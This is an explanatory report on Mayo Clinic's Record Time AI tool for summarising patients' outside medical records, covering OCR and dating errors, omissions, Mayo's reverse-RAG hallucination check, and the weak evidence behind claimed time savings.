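# Mayo Clinic's tests of AI tools for reading patient records

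## What CNN reported, and why outside medical records are hard to read

Record Time is an AI tool that Mayo Clinic physicians use to read through the medical records that patients bring from other hospitals. Mayo is one of the best-known hospital systems in the United States, based in Rochester, Minnesota, with large campuses in Arizona and Florida. Many of its patients have already seen several doctors elsewhere and bring records from those visits.

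Clare Duffy reported on the tool, Record Time, for CNN on 16 July 2026 in *One of the world's most prominent hospitals is testing how AI can…*. She wrote that it summarizes a patient's documents, puts them in chronological order and makes them easier to search. Mayo developed it with the company Scale AI.

Duffy interviewed Alexander Ryu, an internal medicine physician who uses the tool and is vice chair of innovation in Mayo's Department of Medicine; Matthew Callstrom, the radiologist who directs Mayo's generative AI program; and Jason Droege, the chief executive of Scale AI. All three have some stake in the tool's success, and she quoted no outside clinician or independent researcher. Their accounts may still be accurate, and Ryu was describing his own working day, but figures such as his estimate of five to 30 minutes saved per visit come only from Mayo. The report came out a day after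 Scale AI's announcement, *Mayo Clinic + Scale* (2026), which lists shorter record review before the first consultation among the partnership's aims.

Record Time is one of many AI systems at Mayo, where Callstrom says about 150 models are in use. Duffy mentioned several others, including software that takes notes during patient visits and software that looks for early signs of pancreatic cancer. She also mentioned a lawsuit by a former Mayo research director, Traci Tamiko Eto, whose claims Mayo disputes, according to MPR News' *'If you're not first, you're last'* (2026).

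Every hospital has to read some outside medical records, meaning documents about a patient from other hospitals or clinics, but Mayo has to read an unusual number. Duffy wrote that many of its patients come for a third or fourth opinion and bring unsorted documents. Ryu put the volume at "tens of millions of pages every year". Earlier opinions add records, so the patients with the thickest files will often be the ones whose diagnosis is least settled.

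### Why the records do not simply flow between hospitals

Mayo's own records have long been orderly. According to Government Technology, it standardised how its doctors wrote notes in the early 1900s, down to the type of paper and ink, and moved all its records onto software from Epic in 2018. This kind of software is called an electronic health record (EHR), and it holds a hospital's patient notes, results, orders and scanned documents. Nearly every American hospital now has one, so readers may wonder why one hospital's EHR can't just send a patient's file to another's.

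Hospitals can already share many records electronically. Epic supplies 48% of the country's large health systems and has run a record-sharing network, Care Everywhere, since 2008. According to TechTarget's *Epic's TEFCA expansion*, Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, started the network after one of her husband's patients died in an out-of-town emergency department that could not get the patient's history. Epic says on its *Care Everywhere* page that the network exchanges 32 million charts a day, half of them with other companies' platforms, and operates in 11 countries. Patients from other countries are therefore likely to bring paper records or PDFs.

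Hospitals still exchange many records outside such networks, according to a national survey funded by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), a federal office. ONC's *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026) reports that 93% of hospitals received care summaries electronically in 2025, but only 79% integrated them into their own records, a share that has barely changed since 2022. In 2025, 59% of hospitals often received care summaries through their EHR vendor's network, up from 26% in 2018. Yet 35% still often received them by mail or fax, and another 46% sometimes did. Frequent use of mail or fax has fallen since 2018, but occasional use has grown, and the combined share rose from 76% to 81%.

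Just over half of the hospitals answered the 2025 survey. ONC asked about care summaries, the short documents meant to follow a patient from one place to the next. A specialist giving a third opinion usually wants more, such as the operation reports, the pathology and the scans themselves.

Millions of patients still carry their CT and MRI scans between appointments on CDs, and Epic released a way to exchange full-quality images only in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases Care Everywhere diagnostic image exchange to tackle healthcare's 'CD problem'* (2026). Small hospitals have also used paper more than large ones. In older Government Accountability Office figures, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *The types of hospitals still most likely to share medical records*, mail or fax was the most common of four methods at small hospitals (47.4%) and the least common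 at medium and large ones (30.3%).

*A user needs assessment to inform health information exchange design and implementation* (2015) found that physicians in one internal medicine department requested outside records in 2,091 admissions and received no documents in 814 of them. About a quarter of the physicians thought the process took too long to be useful. That was more than ten years ago, and the rate is probably better now that the networks have grown. But clinicians don't always use the records available to them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital interoperability by the numbers* reports that 71% of hospitals routinely had the outside information they needed in electronic form at the point of care, while the figure for clinicians using it was 42%.

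In a Mayo study, *Salience of Medical Concepts of Inside Clinical Texts and Outside Medical Records*, Moon, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined the faxed records of 294 patients who came to Mayo's heart department in spring 2016. The average patient had about 41 pages, or roughly 8,000 words. A fax is a picture of a page, so a computer cannot search its text without converting it first. Dates were not marked consistently, and nurse practitioners had to enter each document's date and type by hand. All of these pages were typewritten, and handwriting is even harder to read. A patient who has been to three hospitals may well bring three copies of the same discharge summary.

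Moon and colleagues then used software to extract medical concepts, such as drugs, disorders and tests, from the faxes and from the notes that Mayo's consultants wrote at the first visit and over the next 90 days. Only about 16% of the concepts in the faxes also appeared in Mayo's notes. Of those, 26% first appeared in notes written after the first visit.

The doctors may have missed some of that 26%. One patient, for instance, already had cirrhosis, and it came up only in the later notes. But there were more ordinary explanations too. Patients at a first heart appointment tend not to mention chronic gum disease, for example. Moon and colleagues also did not check how accurately their software had read the faxes, which is a reason for caution about the exact percentages.

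The 16% seems to deserve more attention. Most of an outside record probably has no bearing on why the patient came to Mayo, but a small part does, and that part looks much like the rest. The physician also can't assume that the earlier diagnosis is correct. One of the heart patients came for a second opinion on a diagnosis of a rare disease of the right ventricle, and Mayo's examinations found no evidence of it. A summary could have repeated that diagnosis accurately and still misled the physician.

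### How Mayo's staff read the records before AI

In chart review, clinicians read a patient's record to find what matters for a visit or a decision. This is slow even when every document is already in the EHR. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes records that hold hundreds to thousands of notes, and clinicians who keep switching between screens to put a history together. A search function helps, but it can miss relevant notes, according to *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025).

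Outside medical records go through a process before anyone starts reading them. *What is this Patient Being Seen For?*, a Mayo Clinic poster (2022), maps that process. In 2020, a Mayo office noticed that clinicians and schedulers were spending more time on outside records. A project team interviewed staff from more than 20 specialties across the three main campuses and listed the steps. The team looked only at patients who come to Mayo under its specialty contracts, in areas such as transplants, cancer and spine surgery, so its numbers may not hold for every Mayo visit.

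After a referral, a scheduler contacts the patient within two days and works through an appointment form. This takes between 20 minutes and two hours, much of it spent on the information needed to collect the records. Staff check whether everything necessary is in Care Everywhere. If it isn't, the patient sends records by email or fax, or the scheduler requests them. Staff then download or scan whatever arrives and upload it into Epic.

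The project team expected the collection to run to between 50 and 500 pages by then, depending on how complex the patient is. In its instructions to referring doctors, Mayo Clinic asks for a single PDF, newest documents first, with a limit of 50 pages, the low end of that range.

A nurse reviews all of this and writes a summary, which takes one to four hours. If something is missing, the request goes out again, and the new pages also need reading and summarising. The physician receives the summary before the visit and reviews it along with the records.

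The nurse's summary matters so much because reading the full records takes so long. Without it, a physician with 30 minutes to read 200 pages would have nine seconds a page. The faxes in the heart study had about 200 words on a page, so the physician would have to read more than 1,300 words a minute, roughly five times an ordinary reading speed. At an ordinary speed, the 200 pages would take nearly three hours, which is consistent with the one to four hours that Mayo's nurses needed. In practice, a physician with half an hour would not read every page. They would probably skim the records and miss useful information, which Moon and colleagues describe as the worst case.

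Some of the project team's remedies did not involve AI. Staff had been asking other hospitals for nearly all of a patient's records, then complaining about how many irrelevant pages came back, so the team rewrote the request templates to be more specific. In the poster's example, an orthopaedic team may need only the records about the left hip.

The team also hoped machine learning would help, and Mayo's cancer center was already piloting an application that indexed outside records and highlighted the important parts. Mayo Clinic estimated that nurses spent an average of 180 minutes per patient on indexing, reviewing and summarising before the application, and its goal was to reduce that to 120 minutes. The estimates came from interviews with staff, and a survey to validate the savings was still planned. Mayo wrote in the poster that the pilot "reduced nursing time", but no one had measured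 how long the work took with the application. The poster is therefore good evidence that the reading took hours, but rather weak evidence that software had shortened it.

### From a picture of a page to an answer

Software that takes over part of this reading must first turn each page image into searchable text, a step called optical character recognition (OCR). OCR works well on clean typed pages but less well when the scan is noisy, the layout is odd or the resolution is low. Small errors can matter a great deal in a medical record. For example, a dose of 1.5 mg becomes 15 mg if OCR misses the decimal point.

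Once the text was available, the software in the 2019 heart study matched phrases to a standard vocabulary of medical terms, so that "cardiac" and "structure of heart" both counted as "heart". This is useful for finding information, but it does not produce an account that a physician could read before a visit. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text, can produce such an account by summarising documents, and can also answer questions about them.

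A physician may also want the answer to one question about a 500-page record rather than a summary. A common method for this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the record for relevant passages, which a language model uses to write an answer. For example, a physician might ask whether a patient can take a blood thinner, and the search might find four pages that mention the drug. If the search misses a fifth page, which shows that another doctor stopped the drug after a bleed, the model's answer will leave out the fact that should have decided it.

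That failure is an omission, meaning an important fact in the source documents that an AI output leaves out. A summary of the heart patient's faxes that skipped the cirrhosis would have had the same fault. A hallucination is a statement in an AI output that the source documents do not support, such as a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient whose records never mention it. Omissions are arguably harder for a busy physician to catch. The physician can see a false statement and look for its source in the records, but would have to know the records already to notice that a fact is missing. Physicians use the tool because they don't have time to read the records.

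## Record Time: how it works and what it is said to save

Mayo was already working on Record Time before the tool used large language models, judging by a 2023 award from its own Generative AI Program for "Incorporating LLMs into RecordTime to Enhance Outside Records Review Efficiency". Mayo Clinic's *Alexander J. Ryu, M.D*, the staff profile of the physician CNN interviewed, lists the award and his role as chief of RecordTime since 2022.

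In Becker's Hospital Review's *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic's more than 500 AI models*, Richard Gray, who runs Mayo's Arizona operations, described two teams that were both trying to make outside medical records easier to review. One team organised the records and made them searchable, while the other built a generative AI assistant that Mayo later stopped. Mayo kept funding the search project, and Mayo staff now use the result. Gray didn't name either project, so identifying the search project as Record Time is an inference, though his description matches closely.

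Record Time may also be the application that Mayo's cancer center was piloting in 2022, when Mayo hoped to cut the time nurses spent on each patient's records from 180 minutes to 120. The year and the task match, but Mayo's poster (Mayo Clinic, 2022) doesn't name the application, and it could have been another company's product.

Mayo's poster presents the 120 minutes as a goal. *What is this Patient Being Seen For?*, a text version of the same project by Stevens, McAllister and colleagues, lists two hours as the estimated time after the improvements and doesn't mention a goal. Someone who read only the text version would reasonably conclude that Mayo had already saved the hour.

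Record Time was in use by July 2025, when Becker's Hospital Review's *6 things to know about Mayo Clinic's 97 AI algorithms* listed it among the 97 and described it as a way to extract information quickly from outside records. A month later, Micky Tripathi, Mayo's chief AI implementation officer, discussed it in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Inside Mayo Clinic's push to become health care's AI powerhouse* (2025), which called it a generative AI tool. Record Time therefore used language models by the summer of 2025 at the latest. In an essay for the Milken Institute, Mayo also wrote that it had deployed large language models on patients' data, including outside medical records.

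Mayo doesn't seem to have published how many or which staff use Record Time. Ryu uses it himself, and Tripathi mentioned its use in Mayo's community hospitals. According to Mayo's research profile of Ryu, he co-leads a team building record-review software for clinical care and for triage, which means deciding which patients to see, how soon and in which department. It would be useful to know whether the nurses who write the pre-visit summaries also use Record Time. They spend one to four hours per patient, so they have far more time to save than a physician preparing for a visit.

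### Scale AI's part in the tool

Scale AI is an American company that grew by labelling data for training AI models and now also sells software for building AI applications. Meta bought a 49% stake in it in June 2025. It's unclear when Scale AI joined the work on Record Time. In 2025, The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that Mayo had built the tool and didn't mention a partner. That October, in Nemours Children's Health's podcast *Exploring Mayo Clinic's AI Evolution with Micky Tripathi, PhD, MPP*, Tripathi also described Mayo's 97 tools as internally developed. By July 2026, Duffy credited Scale AI with helping to develop Record Time.

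These accounts can all be true, since Mayo may have built the search tool and later brought in Scale AI to work on the summaries. Scale AI wrote that its work with Mayo runs on the Scale Generative AI Platform, its software for building applications on language models, which is some evidence for this explanation. But neither organisation has explained who built which part or named the language model that writes the summaries.

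Scale AI says that "data remains within Mayo Clinic's secure, HIPAA-compliant environment". HIPAA is the federal law that protects the privacy of health information held by hospitals and the companies working for them. If the statement is accurate, the records don't move to Scale AI's own servers or to Meta's. The statement doesn't specify whether Scale AI's employees can look at records inside Mayo's environment, for example to check the tool's output, or whether anyone uses the records to improve the software.

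### From a scan to a summary

Ryu's team does not appear to have published a paper, patent or talk on how Record Time works. The public description consists of a few sentences from Tripathi and Duffy. The table compares those sentences with the steps such a system generally needs.

| Step | What is public about Record Time |
|---|---|
| Extract text from PDFs and handwriting | Tripathi described this step to The Minnesota Star Tribune |
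| Identify each document's type and date | Nothing, though date order requires a date for each document |
| Put the documents in order | Duffy reported that the tool does this |
| Index the text for search | Duffy reported easier searching, without the method |
| Write a summary for the visit | Duffy reported that the tool does this, without the model or its instructions |

Everything below about how the steps work and fail describes such systems in general. Record Time may have safeguards that Mayo hasn't mentioned.

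The first problem arises before any software runs. Moon and colleagues noted in their heart study that some outside records did not reach Mayo in time for the first consultation. Mayo's physicians then ordered new tests without them, and the consultants often no longer needed the records by the time they came. A summary written the evening before a visit could therefore be accurate about the records it covers but lack an important one that had not yet arrived.

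Traditional OCR software extracts text by comparing the shapes on a page with known letters and digits. It makes mistakes where the shapes are unclear, such as reading a faxed 1 as a 7. Newer AI models can read an image of the page directly and use the surrounding words to work out an unclear one, which helps a lot with handwriting. But their mistakes can be harder to spot. Old OCR might turn "penicillin" into "penici11in", which a person would notice at once, whereas a language model that can't read a drug name may write the correctly spelled name of a different drug.

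Even a small error rate matters when a file has many pages. *Streamlining data recording through optical character recognition* tested OCR in intensive care units in three countries, where staff photographed medical devices and the software copied the readings into a database. The software got 96.9% of 1,018 data points right, leaving about 32 wrong. That figure is useful for a rough calculation, but it isn't an estimate of Record Time's accuracy, because a device screen is probably easier to read than an old fax.

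The heart patients had about 41 pages each. If software reads one date per page with 96.9% accuracy and its errors are independent, the chance of getting all 41 dates right is 0.969^41, or about 27%. Nearly three patients in four would have at least one wrong date in their file. Most of those errors would do no harm, since most pages have little to do with the visit, but nobody knows in advance which pages matter.

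A PDF from another hospital may contain thirty documents in one file, with nothing to mark where each begins. The software has to find the boundaries, then identify each document's date and its type, such as a discharge summary, laboratory result or referral letter. If it misses a boundary, it may give the second document the first one's date. If it labels a scan request as a scan result, the timeline may show a scan that never took place.

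Dates can be hard to interpret even when they are legible. One page can carry the date of the visit, the date the doctor signed the note, the patient's date of birth and the date the page was faxed. Software that picks the fax date will make a letter from 2012 appear recent. The date 03/04/2024 means March 4 at an American hospital but 3 April at most European ones, which matters at a clinic with patients from around the world.

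*A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how accurately software can read records, though on a much narrower task. The system handles scanned paper forms, including three common tests of memory and thinking. One module identifies the form, and another extracts the fields and scores. Two language models read each page, and a person checks it if the models disagree. End-to-end accuracy on the cognitive tests was 88%, even though the system only had to recognise a few known forms, whereas outside records come in any format a hospital uses.

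Having two models read each page is a sensible safeguard because it lets staff spend their time on the difficult pages. But both models may misread the same smudge in the same way, in which case they agree and no person checks the page.

**Putting the documents in order.** Sorting by date is trivial for a computer and adds few mistakes, but it makes mistakes from earlier steps more serious because physicians use a document's position to judge which facts are current. If a patient brings copies of the same discharge summary from two hospitals and the software reads a different date on each, one hospital stay appears as two. Tripathi said on the Nemours Children's Health podcast that hospitals have to clean up duplicates in patient records before they can use AI on their data.

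**Indexing for search.** An index lists which words appear on which pages, so that a search doesn't have to go through the whole file again. A simple index finds only exact matches, so a search for "penicillin" will miss a page where OCR garbled the word, or one that mentions only "amoxicillin", a drug of the same family. Many newer systems also search by meaning. They convert each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages about similar things, and a search returns the nearest matches. This would probably find the page that mentions amoxicillin, but it may also rank a vague but similar-sounding passage above the one the physician needs.

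A physician who searches for "seizure" and finds nothing will tend to conclude that the patient never had one, even if the word is in a handwritten note that the software couldn't read.

A 500-page file, at 200 words a page, has about 100,000 words, which many current language models can take in at once. A system can also use retrieval-augmented generation, which is cheaper and faster but may miss a passage. Mayo hasn't said which approach Record Time uses to write its summaries.

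The model then has to select what is relevant to the patient's visit. A heart valve operation from 1998 belongs in a summary for a cardiologist, and probably in one for a dentist, because some patients with artificial valves need antibiotics before dental work. It may not belong in one for a dermatologist. So even if the model reads every page correctly and the summary contains no false statements, the summary can still be a poor one for that visit.

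Language models can also correct some earlier errors. If OCR turns a daily dose of 1.5 mg into 15 mg, and six other pages give the dose as 1.5 mg, a good model may detect the conflict and use the right figure, or at least flag it. Older software would have copied the error into a list. But a model can make this correction only when other pages contain the right information, and it can wrongly reject a figure that differs because a doctor changed the dose.

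### A misread date, followed through the steps

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman brings 150 pages of records to Mayo from three hospitals. In 2011 she developed a rash after taking penicillin, and her doctor wrote a letter recording an allergy. In 2019 an allergy clinic tested her and found that she could take penicillin safely. Her file contains both the letter and the test result, but the letter is a fax of a fax, and the software reads its date as 2021.

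That date falls within the patient's lifetime and isn't in the future, so a simple check would let it pass. The software sorts the letter into 2021, two years after the clinic's test. When the physician searches for "penicillin", both documents come up, with the allergy letter first because it seems to be newer. The language model receives the same timeline, writes that the patient tested negative in 2019 but reacted to penicillin again in 2021, and lists a current penicillin allergy.

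A careful person would have drawn the model's conclusion from that timeline. The physician accepts it and prescribes a different antibiotic, which for some infections works less well or has more side effects.

The same mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose the clinic cleared the patient in 2019, she had a serious reaction in 2021, and the software dates that reaction to 2011. The summary would then describe an old allergy that later testing ruled out, and a physician who trusts it might prescribe penicillin.

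Dating errors can also make a stopped drug appear among a patient's current medicines. If a doctor stopped the drug in 2024 but the software dates the letter recording this to 2014, a 2020 medication list that includes the drug will appear to be more recent.

These errors are hard to catch because each event in the summary comes from a real page. A link from the summary to the source page would help only if the physician opened the letter, checked the date and noticed the smudged digit. Asking the patient might work better, since many people remember whether a bad reaction happened five or fifteen years ago. But some don't, and patients who arrive confused or unconscious can't answer.

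Neither Mayo nor Scale AI appears to have published how often Record Time gets a date wrong. The rate could be very low.

### The minutes and lives it is said to save

Mayo and Scale AI have made three claims about the tool's benefits. Ryu says it saves him five to 30 minutes of preparation per visit. Scale AI says doctors spend an average of 11 more minutes with each patient. Tripathi believes it has probably saved lives. None of these claims came with a sample size, a comparison group or an error rate, and neither organisation seems to have published them elsewhere. Mayo may have better internal figures, since Callstrom told Duffy that it measures each tool's performance before testing it more widely.

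#### Ryu's five to 30 minutes

Duffy didn't mention that Ryu, who uses the tool, is also in charge of it. Ryu knows it better than almost anyone, so he is a good source on what it can do but a weak one on how much time it saves a typical physician.

His range is also wide. A physician with eight such visits in a day would save 40 minutes at the low end and four hours at the high end. Ryu said the saving depends on how complex the case is, which is plausible, but Duffy's report doesn't give the share of visits near either end. According to Mayo Clinic, Ryu treats acutely ill hospital patients. A surgeon who sees outpatients for a third opinion may prepare differently.

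Since the tool saves half an hour at most by this estimate, physicians can't have been reading files in full before, which takes nearly three hours for 200 pages. They more likely skimmed the file or searched for particular documents. A colleague who used to skim for five minutes might save no time and still benefit, because the summary includes something they would have missed. Ryu told Duffy that the tool helps him in this way too. This could well be the more important benefit, and counting minutes doesn't measure it.

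Any time spent checking the summary against the records has to come off the saving. It isn't clear whether Ryu subtracted it.

A better estimate wouldn't be hard to produce. The intensive care study, *Streamlining data recording through optical character recognition*, reported that data entry took an average of 3.4 minutes per patient with the software and 6.0 without it. Mayo could make a similar comparison by timing physicians as they prepare for similar patients, with Record Time for half of them, and counting the important facts each physician misses.

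#### Scale AI's eleven minutes

Scale AI wrote that "since launch, doctors are spending an average of eleven more minutes with each patient". This probably refers to Record Time, since it appears under the heading of record review, but the announcement never names the tool. It also doesn't give the launch date, so readers can't tell which months Scale AI compared. They also can't tell whether the same doctors were seeing the same kinds of patients in both periods.

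Scale AI added that doctors achieved this "while reliably maintaining an expert standard of care". The announcement includes no definition of that standard and no comparison of care with and without the tool, both of which would be needed to support the claim.

Ryu's estimate of five to 30 minutes is time he no longer spends preparing, while Scale AI's eleven minutes is extra time in the room with the patient. Saved preparation time becomes time with the patient only if the physician's schedule allows it, so Scale AI's figure doesn't confirm Ryu's estimate, even though it falls within the same range.

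If a physician spends the first 15 minutes of a 45-minute appointment reading records, saving eleven minutes of reading lets her see the patient for 41 minutes instead of 30. If she reads the records at home the night before, she already spends the full 45 minutes with the patient, so the tool gives her eleven minutes of her evening back and her patients notice no difference. A hospital could also use the saved time to book more appointments, in which case each patient might get no extra time.

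Time with patients can also rise for reasons unrelated to outside records. Mayo uses software that drafts visit notes from the conversation, which could also free up time for talking. Longer appointments or more complicated patients would also increase time with patients. Separating these causes requires a comparison group.

Eleven minutes per patient is also a lot. It adds up to almost two hours a day for a physician who sees ten patients. That time has to come from preparation, paperwork, a longer working day or seeing fewer people. It could come from preparation if the records are as thick as Mayo's often are, but an average that large should show up clearly in the appointment data, which Mayo could easily publish.

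#### Tripathi's saved lives

According to The Minnesota Star Tribune, Tripathi thinks the technology has "likely saved lives" at Mayo's community hospitals because it finds important facts, such as an allergy, that are easy to miss in a long file. He gave no cases or numbers to support this.

A search tool could plausibly find important information that a busy physician would overlook. One of Mayo's heart patients had cirrhosis that appeared only in later notes, and a missed drug allergy can kill. With tens of millions of pages arriving each year, it would be a little surprising if such a tool had never made a find like this.

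Showing that the tool saved a life is much harder, because it requires showing that the physician was about to give the drug and that every other check would have failed. Hospitals usually ask patients about allergies on arrival, and pharmacists review prescriptions. The tool would make the biggest difference for patients who can't speak for themselves or who have forgotten a reaction from decades ago. Community hospitals see such patients because they treat emergencies.

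The harm would have to count too. If a summary leaves out an allergy and the physician, reassured, doesn't look further, the tool has made that patient less safe. Such cases are harder to notice than the successes. A physician who finds a buried allergy thanks to the software will remember it and may well tell Tripathi, but no physician can report an allergy they never learned about. If the patient then reacts badly, the staff may not trace the reaction to the omission.

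## Checking an AI summary against the record it came from

Physicians who test AI summaries tend to notice more omissions than hallucinations. At UC San Diego, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries from a tool built into Epic's software. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, counted 46 comments about missing information and five about hallucinations or other false statements. One summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although it was in one of the notes the tool had summarised. Another described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had written "severe".

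The physicians could comment only on what they noticed, so there were probably more omissions than they reported. But the tool ran on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only about 6,000 words at a time, so it sometimes couldn't take in all the notes. Newer models can handle far more.

Omissions take more work to find than hallucinations. Lin, Welch and colleagues point out in *OmitEHR* (2026) that hallucinations can be found by checking each statement in the summary, but there is no ready-made list of what the summary left out. Finding omissions requires first deciding which facts in the record matter.

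Published error rates vary a lot, partly because researchers count different things. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and 44% of the hallucinations were serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Williams and colleagues found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits and omissions in 47%, as Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *CARE*.

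The hallucination rates of 1.47% and 42% are closer than they look, because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of summaries. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, and the errors are independent, a 20-sentence summary has about a 26% chance of containing at least one. The 67% error rate alleged in the lawsuit over MAYA, another of Mayo's record tools, is also hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of.

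### Mayo's "reverse RAG"

VentureBeat's *Mayo Clinic secret weapon against AI hallucinations reverse RAG in action* describes Mayo's method for catching hallucinations. Callstrom explained that Mayo started with discharge summaries, the documents written at the end of a hospital stay, and used ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. Early versions made odd mistakes, such as getting the patient's age wrong.

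Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) retrieves passages before the model writes anything. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Understanding Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) describes how ChatGPT-4 accurately answered a question about a diabetes drug and then claimed to have a master's degree in public health. RAG can limit a model to sources that health professionals already trust, but the model can still misstate the right passages after retrieving them.

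Mayo therefore added a check after each summary was written. Its language model split the summary into individual facts and matched them to the source documents, and a second model scored how well each fact aligned with its source. VentureBeat called this "reverse RAG" because the search for evidence comes after the text. It can be combined with ordinary RAG, which searches for material to help the model write.

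According to the article, Mayo also used CURE (clustering using representatives), an algorithm that groups similar data points and detects outliers. Mayo combined it with language models and vector databases, which allow searching by meaning, to double-check what the system retrieved. It's not clear exactly what CURE grouped. It may have grouped passages by subject, so that a statement far from every group would look suspicious. The matching and scoring could work without clustering, so CURE is probably a refinement rather than the core of the method.

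Mayo later used the technique on outside medical records. Callstrom said reviewing and summarising them could take a practitioner about 90 minutes, while AI could do it in about 10. Ninety minutes is plausible, given that Mayo's nurses spent one to four hours on such summaries. But the saving of 80 minutes is far more than the five to 30 that Ryu reported for Record Time. This is perhaps because Callstrom was describing the whole job of preparing an overview, and Ryu a physician's preparation for a visit. It isn't clear whether the 10 minutes include time for a clinician to check the result.

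Callstrom said that the system was "effectively solving most retrieval-related hallucinations", and VentureBeat wrote that it had eliminated nearly all of them in uses other than diagnosis. Neither gave an error rate or a sample size. Both claims are only about hallucinations, so they don't show that the summaries were complete.

Record Time also summarises outside records at Mayo, but neither Mayo nor Scale AI appears to have said that it uses reverse RAG, and the article never mentions the tool.

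### How the check works, step by step

Mayo doesn't seem to have published the details of its check. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from Stanford in much more depth. One example is an AI summary of a hospital stay by a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct.

A language model first splits the summary into single statements, 30 in this case. This helps because a sentence can be half right, and one verdict on the whole sentence would hide that. But splitting can also introduce errors. Another summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out. The model mismatched a test and a condition, stating that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eye.

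The software splits the patient's record into facts in the same way and stores them in a database. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves the facts that seem most relevant. The best versions of VeriFact retrieved 50 facts per statement, and agreement with clinicians was still improving at 50. If the search misses the only note that supports a true statement, the system may wrongly flag that statement.

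Next, a language model compares the statement with the retrieved facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed. In the example, 27 of the 30 statements were supported. One of the other three was that doctors had put the man on a breathing machine because of worsening septic shock. He was on the machine, but according to the nurses' notes, he needed it for procedures. The summary also listed vomiting among his symptoms, but there was no mention of it in the record.

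The strictness of this comparison matters. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a summary that turns a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy". A lenient model might accept the match because both phrases concern the same drug and event, even though the summary omits the doctor's uncertainty.

Finally, the software can link each supported statement to its source and flag the rest. A developer could also have the model rewrite the flagged statements before a physician sees them.

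This check seems especially weak for outside medical records because it compares the summary with the text in the database, which for a fax is the OCR output. If OCR misread a dose, the software will mark a summary that repeats the wrong dose as supported. A link to the source can expose the error only if it opens the page image rather than the extracted text. The check would also miss a wrong date repeated from a misdated allergy letter.

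Chung and colleagues also acknowledge that VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, including misdiagnoses that doctors have since corrected. And it works poorly for new patients whose earlier records aren't in the hospital's system, because it has nothing to compare the statements with. Many of Mayo's patients are new and have their earlier records elsewhere, so a check like this would need those records in its database first.

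### Support and coverage

Suppose an AI summary of a patient's record contains 20 statements, and the record supports 19 of them. The record contains 25 facts that matter for the visit, and the summary includes 15 of them.

The record supports 19 of the summary's 20 statements, or 95%. The summary covers 15 of the record's 25 important facts, or 60%. A hospital that reported only the 95% would give a misleading picture of the summary.

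Now suppose that every statement has a source link and the physician opens all 20. Nineteen lead to a passage that matches the statement and one doesn't, so the physician finds the hallucination. But the ten missing facts aren't in the summary, so they have no links, and the physician won't discover them by checking the statements that are there.

Deleting the hallucinated statement raises support to 19 out of 19, or 100%, but leaves coverage at 60%. A summary with only one true and important statement would have 100% support and 4% coverage, so a developer who measured only support could improve the score by making summaries shorter. If the developer measured only coverage, a copy of the whole record would score 100% but save nobody any time.

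Coverage is also harder to measure because someone has to decide that the record contains 25 important facts rather than 20 or 40. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians review 250 possible omissions. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. The same summary might cover 60% of the facts on one physician's list and 75% of those on another's.

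### How well automated checks agree with clinicians

To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues used the records of 100 patients from a public database of intensive care stays. They collected 13,290 statements from summaries written by an AI and by the patients' own doctors. Twenty-five clinicians spent a combined 1,618 hours judging whether the records supported the statements, with three clinicians judging each one. On AI-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus up to 92.7% of the time, while the highest agreement among the clinicians themselves was 88.5%.

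Chung and colleagues think this suggests that VeriFact is better at fact-checking than the average clinician. That seems a bit generous. VeriFact's 92.7% is for whole sentences, while the clinicians' 88.5% is for shorter statements, on which VeriFact scored almost the same, 88.8%. They also compared VeriFact with a consensus but compared the clinicians with one another, and it's easier to agree with a consensus than with one person, who may make mistakes.

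The record supported most statements in the AI summaries, so much of the clinicians' agreement was on easy cases. Among the short AI-written statements that at least one clinician marked as unsupported, the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Selecting statements this way is bound to lower the figure, but these are the ones a hospital would most want to check reliably.

VeriFact doesn't check for omissions, but a rating scale called PDSQI-9 covers both omissions and hallucinations. Its nine items include "Accurate" (whether the information is correct), "Thorough" (whether the summary covers all the patient's relevant issues), and "Cited" (whether it has appropriate citations). Because each item has its own score, the summary in the example above could do well on "Accurate" and badly on "Thorough".

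*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) tested the scale at the University of Wisconsin, with Epic among the collaborators. The setting was similar to Mayo's, with a physician seeing a new patient who had already seen other clinicians. Seven physicians made 779 evaluations of summaries from a set of 200, and their scores were highly consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.867, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the researchers had told the models to make mistakes in many of the summaries. Physicians will agree more easily when some summaries are obviously bad, so they might agree less about the output of a good tool.

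The scores for thoroughness fell as the notes got longer. This is worrying for Mayo because the faxes in its heart study averaged about 8,000 words, while the notes in the Wisconsin study had a median of about 3,000 words per patient. Newer models may handle long records better.

Each evaluation took a physician about 10 minutes, which is too slow for checking every summary in a hospital, so Croxford and colleagues had a language model apply the same scale. The model took 22 seconds per evaluation, and its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians' scores, according to *Artificial Authority*.

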